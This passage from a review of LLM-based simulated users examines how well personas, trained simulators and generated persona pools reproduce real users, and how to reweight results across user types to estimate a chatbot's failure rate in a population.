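In realsim, describing the simulated user in more detail worsened one of the biggest problems, the mismatch with real users on personal information. With a persona written for the task, the distance from real users on this measure rose from 49.6 to 77.7 for GPT-4o-mini and from 58.0 to 91.5 for GPT-5.2.

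GPT-5-mini invented these personas from a summary of the task. For a conversation about managing diabetes, it might supply "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". A model with such details in its prompt tends to mention them. If the bicycle tester's beginner becomes a nurse who cycles to night shifts, the simulated user will probably mention the night shifts, whereas a real nurse might only ask about the noise. The personas did bring the emotions GPT-5.2 expressed closer to those of real users.

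Telling the simulated user how people behave can also backfire. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work, but it shows that correcting one habit can change others.

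Dou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in SimulatorArena, where detailed profiles brought simulated ratings closer to human ones. The two results are compatible because the personas came from different sources and the studies measured different things.

In SimulatorArena, 107 crowdworkers chose their own maths problems or writing topics and talked to a chatbot, usually for more than 20 minutes. GPT-4o then read each conversation and wrote a profile of the person, covering what they understood, how they wrote and how they reacted to the chatbot. Some versions also included a range for message length. A profile like this restricts what the simulated user does more than an invented biography, which mostly gives it more to talk about.

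Dou and colleagues measured success mainly by whether the simulation gave high ratings to the same groups of conversations as people did. This agreement can improve while the simulated users still behave unrealistically. In the writing task, simulated users with the best profile still averaged 58 words per message, compared with 33 for people.

More detailed profiles were not always better. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification. Describing writing style alone had little effect. As the profiles grew longer, GPT-4o followed fewer of the instructions about interaction, probably because it had too many to follow at once.

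The result for documents may overstate how well the method works. People gave all but the two Phi-3 models, out of nine chatbots, similar ratings, so some of the agreement may come from telling those two apart from the rest. The study also doesn't show how well a profile drawn from one conversation would predict the same person's next conversation.

*PRISM-X* comes closer to that test. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, had described themselves and their values two years before the experiment, so the profiles included nothing from the new conversations. GPT-4o simulated each participant from their profile. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four models. Even with these profiles, however, they predicted individual choices much less well than people's own earlier choices did. They also raised different topics, resembled one another more than the real participants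 did, and were more influenced by an answer's position.

Another way to judge personas is to ask readers whether the conversation looks real. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators thought a real user had taken part in 72% of the simulated conversations when the system used all its persona details, and in 66% when it left some out. They thought the same of 75% of the genuine conversations. With only 16 conversations in each group, the six-point difference amounts to about one conversation, which is weak evidence that the extra details helped.

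A tester who wants realistic simulated beginners would do better to base them on how real beginners write and what they leave out than on invented biographies. Profiles drawn from one set of conversations also need to be tested on another.

### Training on real messages

Training a model on users' messages avoids having to describe all their habits in words. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity to measure how well UserLM predicted real users' messages. A perplexity of 7 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. On conversations from a collection UserLM had not seen in training, its perplexity was 7.42, compared with 20.80 for the best ordinary chat model tested.

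UserLM's opening messages were about as varied as real ones. On a measure of how rarely the messages shared words, UserLM scored 94.55%, real users 94.01% and GPT-4o 74.42%. Over whole conversations in realsim, however, UserLM's vocabulary was much narrower than real users'.

A GPT-4o chatbot solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but a simulated user can also lower the score by explaining the problem badly in ways that people wouldn't. We would need people's results on the same tasks to decide between these explanations.

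The τ-bench comparison shows that UserLM's realism in open conversation, the kind it was trained on, doesn't carry over to every task. UserLM scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below ordinary chat models, and the agent did worse with it than with people. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its messages each included almost twice as many identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, as people's did. The researchers attribute the agent's low success rate to UserLM's difficulty in following complicated instructions. In training, UserLM received only a short summary of what each user wanted, while a τ-bench customer has a list of facts and conditions to respect.

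Training simulated users on conversations from the right setting may make them more realistic. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) trained small models on real customer conversations, and the best of them, with half a billion parameters, did well in tests of realism. A prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low, both with human readers and with a program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Some of the readers were not experts in technical support, so they may have missed customers who tackled their problems in implausible ways.

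### Writing like a user, passing as one and ranking systems

Realism in a simulated user is made up of several qualities, and a more realistic simulated user is not necessarily a better tester. Zerhoudi and colleagues show with AutoSim, their simulated user of search systems, that a simulation can succeed in one respect and fail in another.

Simple features of style, such as message length, were easy to match. The default simulated user wrote messages about three times as long as real ones, but including short messages from real users in the prompt reduced the average to 12.3 words, close to the average for real users.

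It was harder to make simulated messages pass as real ones. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The prompt with real examples produced messages of the right length, but the classifier's AUC was still 0.94. None of the prompts brought the AUC much below 0.85. Training a small Qwen model on real messages lowered it to 0.45.

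Three people also read pairs of conversations and tried to pick the real user. Each chose correctly in 28 to 30 of 30 pairs with the default simulated user, but in only 4 to 11 with the trained one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the trained user from a real one. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and a score as low as 4 suggests that the reader noticed a difference and mistook the simulated user for the real one.

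None of this affected AutoSim's ranking of search systems, which was already accurate with the default user because it depends on how a language model judges the passages each system finds.

More realistic simulated users gave better estimates of how well search would work for real users. The researchers ran real and simulated messages through the same search method and scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing more relevant passages near the top. On 116 messages from a 2024 collection, real users' searches averaged 0.016, while the default simulated user's averaged about 0.15. Prompting the simulated user to write short messages still left the average 0.087 too high. The trained simulated user's average was 0.014 too high, a difference that could be due to chance.

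The errors were concentrated where real users' searches failed. The search found nothing relevant for 86% of the real messages. In those cases, it found something relevant 57% of the time with the default user's wording and 14% with the trained user's. A company that required a score of 0.05 before launch would have approved the search after testing it with the default user, and most of its customers' searches would have failed. On an easier collection from 2023, where real searches worked better, none of the simulated users had a clear bias.

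The "real users" in these collections were the organisers of a research competition, who wrote the messages specifically for the collections, so the trained user may have learned their habits rather than the public's. It also matched them only in aggregate. The top five passages found by its searches had an overlap of 0.17 with those found by the corresponding real searches, where 1 would be complete agreement. That was far better than the default user's 0.01, but a tester could use the trained user only to estimate how often searches fail, not to identify which ones.

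## From user types to a user population

A company about to launch a chatbot wants to know how many of its users the chatbot will fail. Persona tests can't answer this by themselves, even if every simulated user is realistic, because the tester decides how many users of each type to include. The results can support three claims, each harder to justify than the last.

| Claim | Bicycle example | Evidence needed |
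|---|---|---|
| A failure can occur | The chatbot sometimes never finds the crooked wheel | One conversation with a plausible user in which the chatbot is at fault |
| One type fares worse than another | The chatbot finds the crooked wheel less often for beginners than for experts | Matched conversations, enough runs to rule out chance, and signs that real beginners and experts differ in the same way |
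| A failure has a certain frequency | The chatbot fails 30% of a repair shop's customers | An accurate score for each type, the share of each type among the customers, and the problems they bring |

A persona doesn't have to be common or typical to show that a failure can occur. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an imperfect set of simulated users can expose problems before launch, as long as it is diverse. Finding no failures is weaker evidence. If 100 independent conversations all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the simulated users, not to real people of the same type.

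A claim about frequency also has to specify whether it counts conversations or users, because the two rates can be very different. If a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations, and failures are independent, someone who has ten conversations with it has a 65% chance of at least one failure.

### Wrong shares and wrong behaviour

The population score is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its score:

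S = Σ wₖsₖ

Here wₖ is the true share of type k among the users, and sₖ is the chatbot's true score with that type. A tester who uses simulated users has an assumed share, aₖ, and a simulated score, ŝₖ. The error in the estimate has two parts:

Σ aₖŝₖ − Σ wₖsₖ = Σ (aₖ − wₖ)ŝₖ + Σ wₖ(ŝₖ − sₖ)

The sum containing aₖ − wₖ is the error from wrong shares. The sum containing ŝₖ − sₖ is the error from wrong behaviour, where simulated users get different results from real users of the same type.

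In the invented example below, the score is the proportion of users whose problem the chatbot solves. The tester knows nothing about the real users, so the test includes equal numbers of experts and novices.

| | Experts | Novices | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 80% | |
| True score | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Assumed share | 50% | 50% | |
| Simulated score | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

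The company would expect to fail 22.5% of its users but would actually fail 44%, an error of 0.215. Wrong shares account for 0.3 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.045 of this error, and wrong behaviour for 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17.

Suppose the company surveys its users and learns the true shares. The tester can adjust the estimate without running more conversations by giving each expert a weight of 0.4 (20% divided by 50%) and each novice a weight of 1.6. The estimate falls to 0.73, which is still 0.17 too high. No choice of weights could produce the true score of 0.56, because any weighted average of 0.85 and 0.70 lies between them.

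Novices account for 0.16 of the remaining 0.17, so the tester would learn most by watching real novices use the chatbot. Running 10,000 simulated conversations would bring the standard error down to at most half a percentage point, but it wouldn't remove the bias in the estimate.

The sizes of the two parts depend on which error the tester corrects first. Correcting behaviour first would remove 0.125 and leave 0.09 for the shares. Starting with the shares usually makes more sense, since a survey or company records may already contain them.

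### When errors cancel

In the example, the true gap between experts and novices is 0.30, but the simulated gap is 0.15. The simulated gap would have been correct if both scores had been too high by the same amount. A comparison between types can therefore be accurate even when both scores are wrong, if the errors are similar.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how far this happens with simulated survey respondents. Six language models answered 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, and the paper compared their answers with real survey results. All six models shared 58% of the variance in the errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Subtracting one country's errors from another's removes this part, which is nearly two fifths of the total variance.

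The average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for a single country's result to 16.6 points for the difference between two countries. Subtracting one country's result from another's removes the errors they share, but the remaining errors combine.

The results also show that models can agree and still be wrong. Disagreement among the six models was a fairly good sign that a difference between countries was wrong, but it couldn't reveal an error that all six made. If six different models play novices and the chatbot scores 0.70 with each, its score with real novices could still be 0.50.

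Some human data can reveal the common error. Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to estimate the error on each question, then subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 points to 12.9. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse, so the improvement came from knowing the error on that question. A chatbot tester could similarly measure the error with a few types of real users and apply the correction to others. But Zerhoudi studied survey answers, and errors in conversations may be less consistent from one type of user to another.

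### When more experts lower the score

In IQA-EVAL, Li and colleagues also varied the share of simulated users who received the Expert persona, a rare test of what happens when the persona mix changes. The table shows average helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who rated the chatbots | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.30 | 3.87 | 3.93 | 0.621 |
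| 20% Expert | 4.31 | 3.26 | 3.44 | 0.708 |
| 40% Expert | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 0.751 |
| Expert share estimated from the survey | 4.17 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 0.756 |
| 60% Expert | 4.11 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 0.725 |
| 80% Expert | 4.02 | 2.90 | 2.79 | 0.680 |
| Only Expert | 4.37 | 3.57 | 3.33 | 0.778 (with human experts) |
| All people | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | – |
| Human experts | 4.69 | 4.00 | 3.73 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that the persona mix has to be right, because the correlation was highest at their estimated share. That share was probably about half, since its ratings are almost exactly midway between those for 40% and 60%.

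But the average ratings moved further from people's as the share of experts grew. The average difference was 0.25 points with no experts, 0.32 with 20% experts and 0.75 with 80%. A tester predicting how helpful the crowd would find these chatbots would have done better without the Expert persona, even though about half the crowd seem to have been experts.

The reason appears to be that the persona changed the ratings in the wrong direction. Human experts rated all three chatbots higher than the whole crowd did, so adding experts should have raised the scores. In the simulation, each increase in the share of experts from 20% to 80% lowered them. When all the simulated users were experts, they also rated TextBabbage and Davinci lower than the neutral user did, and only TextDavinci higher. In terms of the error split, this is wrong behaviour, including that of the judge, whose instructions also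 changed with the persona, so correcting the shares can't fix it.

Li and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves; it is a reading of their published table. The human experts are a subgroup of the crowd, and the simulated users in the expert-only row stand for that subgroup, while the neutral user stands for the whole crowd. The difference between human experts and the crowd is also small (0.09 to 0.21 points) and could be partly due to chance.

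The rows must differ in something besides the share. For TextBabbage, the neutral user averaged 3.87 and the expert-only row averaged 3.57, so any mixture of the two should fall between them. The four mixtures with fixed shares range from 2.90 to 3.26, all below both averages. The steady fall in the average as the share rises from 20% to 80% is therefore better evidence of the share's effect than a comparison with the expert-only row.

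### Groups that the simulation fits badly

A simulated user can also represent some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer service agent. They had first run the tasks with GPT-4o as the customer too, and chose three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%.

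Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Calibration error is again the average gap between simulated and real success rates.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
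| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation's average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

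Part of the calibration error is due to chance. A group of 40 people produces about 160 conversations, or 27 at each level of difficulty, so the error would probably be several points even if the simulated customer were perfect. The small differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the countries. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its figures are especially uncertain.

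It isn't clear why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. The two American groups wrote messages of similar length and used polite words about equally often. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for AAVE speakers (in 39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%), perhaps by exchanging an item for the wrong version. Dialect and race also coincided, so the study can't separate their effects. Some of the gap could also come from how participants followed the written instructions they were acting out. When Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures, compared with 40% for simulated customers.

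The overall American success rate of 45.2% also depends on each group's share of the participants. Nearly half of the American participants spoke AAVE, because the researchers recruited similar numbers from each group to compare them. If only one customer in ten spoke AAVE, the same success rates within each group would give an overall rate of 49.5%. Recruiting equal groups is sensible for a comparison, but the average needs reweighting before it can describe a population.

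Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city, such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India," didn't reliably help. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Even for India, the average success rate rose from 50% to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% rate with real Indian participants.

Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but increased it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. So a change that makes simulated users more realistic on average can make them less realistic for some groups.

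### Convincing individuals, unconvincing groups

A simulated conversation can look real without representing the group its persona belongs to. In *LLM Roleplay*, Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych (2024) collected 200 conversations from 20 people who used a Llama 2 chatbot for maths, coding and general knowledge. The researchers recorded each person's age group, gender, race, education and whether they were a native English speaker. Four language models then played personas with the same details and goals.

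Another 20 people saw the real and simulated conversations side by side and tried to pick the simulated one. They failed 33.75% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The failure rate was 44% when Mixtral simulated the user and 22.5% when Vicuna did.

This tested whether each conversation was convincing. It didn't test whether simulated older people differed from simulated younger people in the way real ones do, and 20 participants would be too few for that. Adding the demographic details made Mixtral's vocabulary much more varied, but this variety helps represent a population only if it resembles the variety among real people. Tamoyan and colleagues write that the method's sociodemographic representativeness still needs to be assessed.

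*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from people and language models for 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some of the 3,200 participants, recruited in the United States, answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four language models from 2023 answered the same questions while playing members of each group.

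The models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than answers from the group's own members. For a question about what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). GPT-4 also tended to make the disability relevant to everything. When asked about immigration, it answered that someone with impaired vision might see the issue differently because they couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

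The researchers attribute this to the training data. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so when a text names a group, the writer may well not belong to it. Using a typical name instead of a label such as "Black man" generally brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. It helped less for White men and women.

The models also flattened the groups, giving a narrower range of answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising its temperature, which makes its output more random, led to nonsense before the answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that flattening will persist in newer models because training rewards the most likely text. Their evidence comes from old models and survey questions, but PRISM-X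 has since found that simulated chatbot users resembled one another more than real participants did.

Flattening can distort failure rates because failures often come from unusual members of a group. Suppose a third of beginners never mention the puncture, and the bicycle chatbot fails all of them. If the language model always writes the most typical beginner, who does mention it, the simulated failure rate will be zero no matter how many beginners it writes.

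In the invented example above, the simulated gap between user types was too small, but exaggerated simulations can also make it too large. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates a subject's defining characteristics, making the subject easier to identify. If simulated beginners are helpless and simulated experts speak only in technical terms, the chatbot may appear to treat the two types more differently than it would treat real beginners and experts.

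These problems matter less to a tester who only wants to find failures. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured how many different answers the models gave to questions such as what harm a new app might cause. Personas based on hobbies, personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as personas based on race, gender, age or disability. A tester looking for rare faults can therefore vary the simulated user's patience or writing style without asking a model to imitate an ethnic group.

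### Who ends up in a generated pool

Many testers also use a language model to generate the user profiles. In *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller (2025) had GPT-4o and o1 each create 100 prospective students as users of a chatbot about degree programmes at the Technical University of Berlin. They prompted the models to make the users diverse and also to reflect the real-world distribution.

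| | GPT-4o | o1 | Real students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 61 | 45 | 34.7% |
| Men | 31 | 45 | 65.2% |
| Other genders ("diverse") | 5 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Looking for a master's degree | 100 | 44 | – |

GPT-4o made every user a prospective master's student, although the template also offered bachelor's degrees, exchange visits and "not sure". The o1 users were more evenly spread, but not necessarily representative. The gender figures for real students cover only those already enrolled, who may differ from people asking about a degree.

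Part of the problem is that the instructions asked for two incompatible things. A pool of 100 that matched the university's figures would probably contain nobody in the 0.1% category, while a pool useful for comparing groups needs several people in each. The usual solution is to include enough people from every group and reweight the results afterwards. When 57 of the o1 users talked to the chatbot, GPT-4o judged that 82.46% of the conversations met all the user's goals. That percentage describes the users o1 created, and adjusting it to the real student body would require scores for each group.

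Similar biases appear in other generated pools. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave five models real people's answers to a personality questionnaire and had them write personas to match. The resulting populations were disproportionately young, educated, White, Western and politically progressive.

Some researchers therefore calibrate their pools to real statistics. *MatrAIx* describes 8.3 billion personas, roughly one for every person on Earth, with up to 1,290 attributes each. A program samples the attributes of most synthetic personas and keeps them consistent, so that a native English speaker can't have no English. The researchers also calibrated the collection towards selected demographic distributions. They point out that to represent a population, a collection needs the right combinations of traits as well as plausible individual profiles. For example, if 20% of customers are experts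 and half are in a hurry, hurried experts could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of customers.

In a separate test of persona fidelity, the simulated users correctly showed or suppressed the assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials. This good result doesn't establish that the chatbot would score the same with real hurried experts as with simulated ones. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) similarly finds no rigorous evidence in earlier simulations that the right persona guarantees accurate behaviour.

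Matching personas more closely to the target population seems to help. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) extracted personas from social media, then selected them to match a target population. These personas did better than widely used sets in seven tasks, including surveys. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated answers had larger errors for demographic groups whose personas matched the real respondents less well (correlation 0.63). The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the relationship.

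Even a carefully matched pool of simulated users may not keep its proportions once the conversations begin, because the users can drift differently with different chatbots. Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated users about a trait the persona left open, such as how much they exercise, and writing one of the answers into the persona for both chatbots. This reduced the drift when the trait was relevant to the test. Adding less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the drift worse.

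### Taking the traits from real conversations

A tester can count how often each kind of behaviour occurs in real conversations instead of guessing. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, did this for a benchmark that records how 18 models go about everyday tasks, for instance whether they ask questions before answering. They measured the fluency, politeness and vocabulary range of users' messages in WildChat, and how users reacted after a substantial answer. For example, a user might rephrase the request, or say that something was wrong, with or without explaining what. The researchers then sampled each persona's writing style and way of giving feedback from these distributions.

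This should prevent some of the unrealistic habits of prompted users, such as constant politeness. Three people rated 74 of the simulated messages for naturalness, fit with the conversation and consistency, and the average scores were between 4.55 and 4.68 out of 5. But they had no real users' messages to rate for comparison.

Song and colleagues set several important traits themselves instead of deriving them from the logs. They assigned expertise and tolerance for imperfect answers, presumably because a log doesn't record them, and specified for each task which facts the user would volunteer, reveal only when asked or never reveal. If real users leave out more than these rules assume, the simulation will be too easy even if its spelling and manners are realistic. This matters less for comparing the models' habits, which is the benchmark's purpose, than it would for estimating how many users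 they fail.

Each task also keeps the same persona for every model and every run. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that a difference between two user types could come from their tasks rather than from the personas.

Traits also need to come from logs of people who resemble the target population. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, personas built from data in another domain rarely did better than basic demographic descriptions unless they matched the target population well. People who use a free public chatbot to write stories may not behave like customers with a broken bicycle. Logs also have an entry for each conversation, so a few frequent users can outweigh many occasional ones unless the tester counts each person once.

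The hardest people to represent are those who never appear in the logs, because reweighting cannot recover a group that has no data. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson mention the 37% of the world's population who had never used the internet, and cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by speech.

Logs can also omit people who left because the chatbot failed them. Suppose the chatbot in the invented example fails 40 of 80 novices and 4 of 20 experts, and everyone it fails leaves for good. Novices then make up 71% of the remaining users, down from 80%. A tester using these new shares would calculate a population score of 0.586, up from 0.56, even with perfectly accurate scores for both types. The chatbot would seem to have improved only because a larger proportion of novices than experts had left. To avoid this, the company could base the user shares on everyone who might need the chatbot, including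 customers who telephone the shop instead, and recruit some of them to try it.
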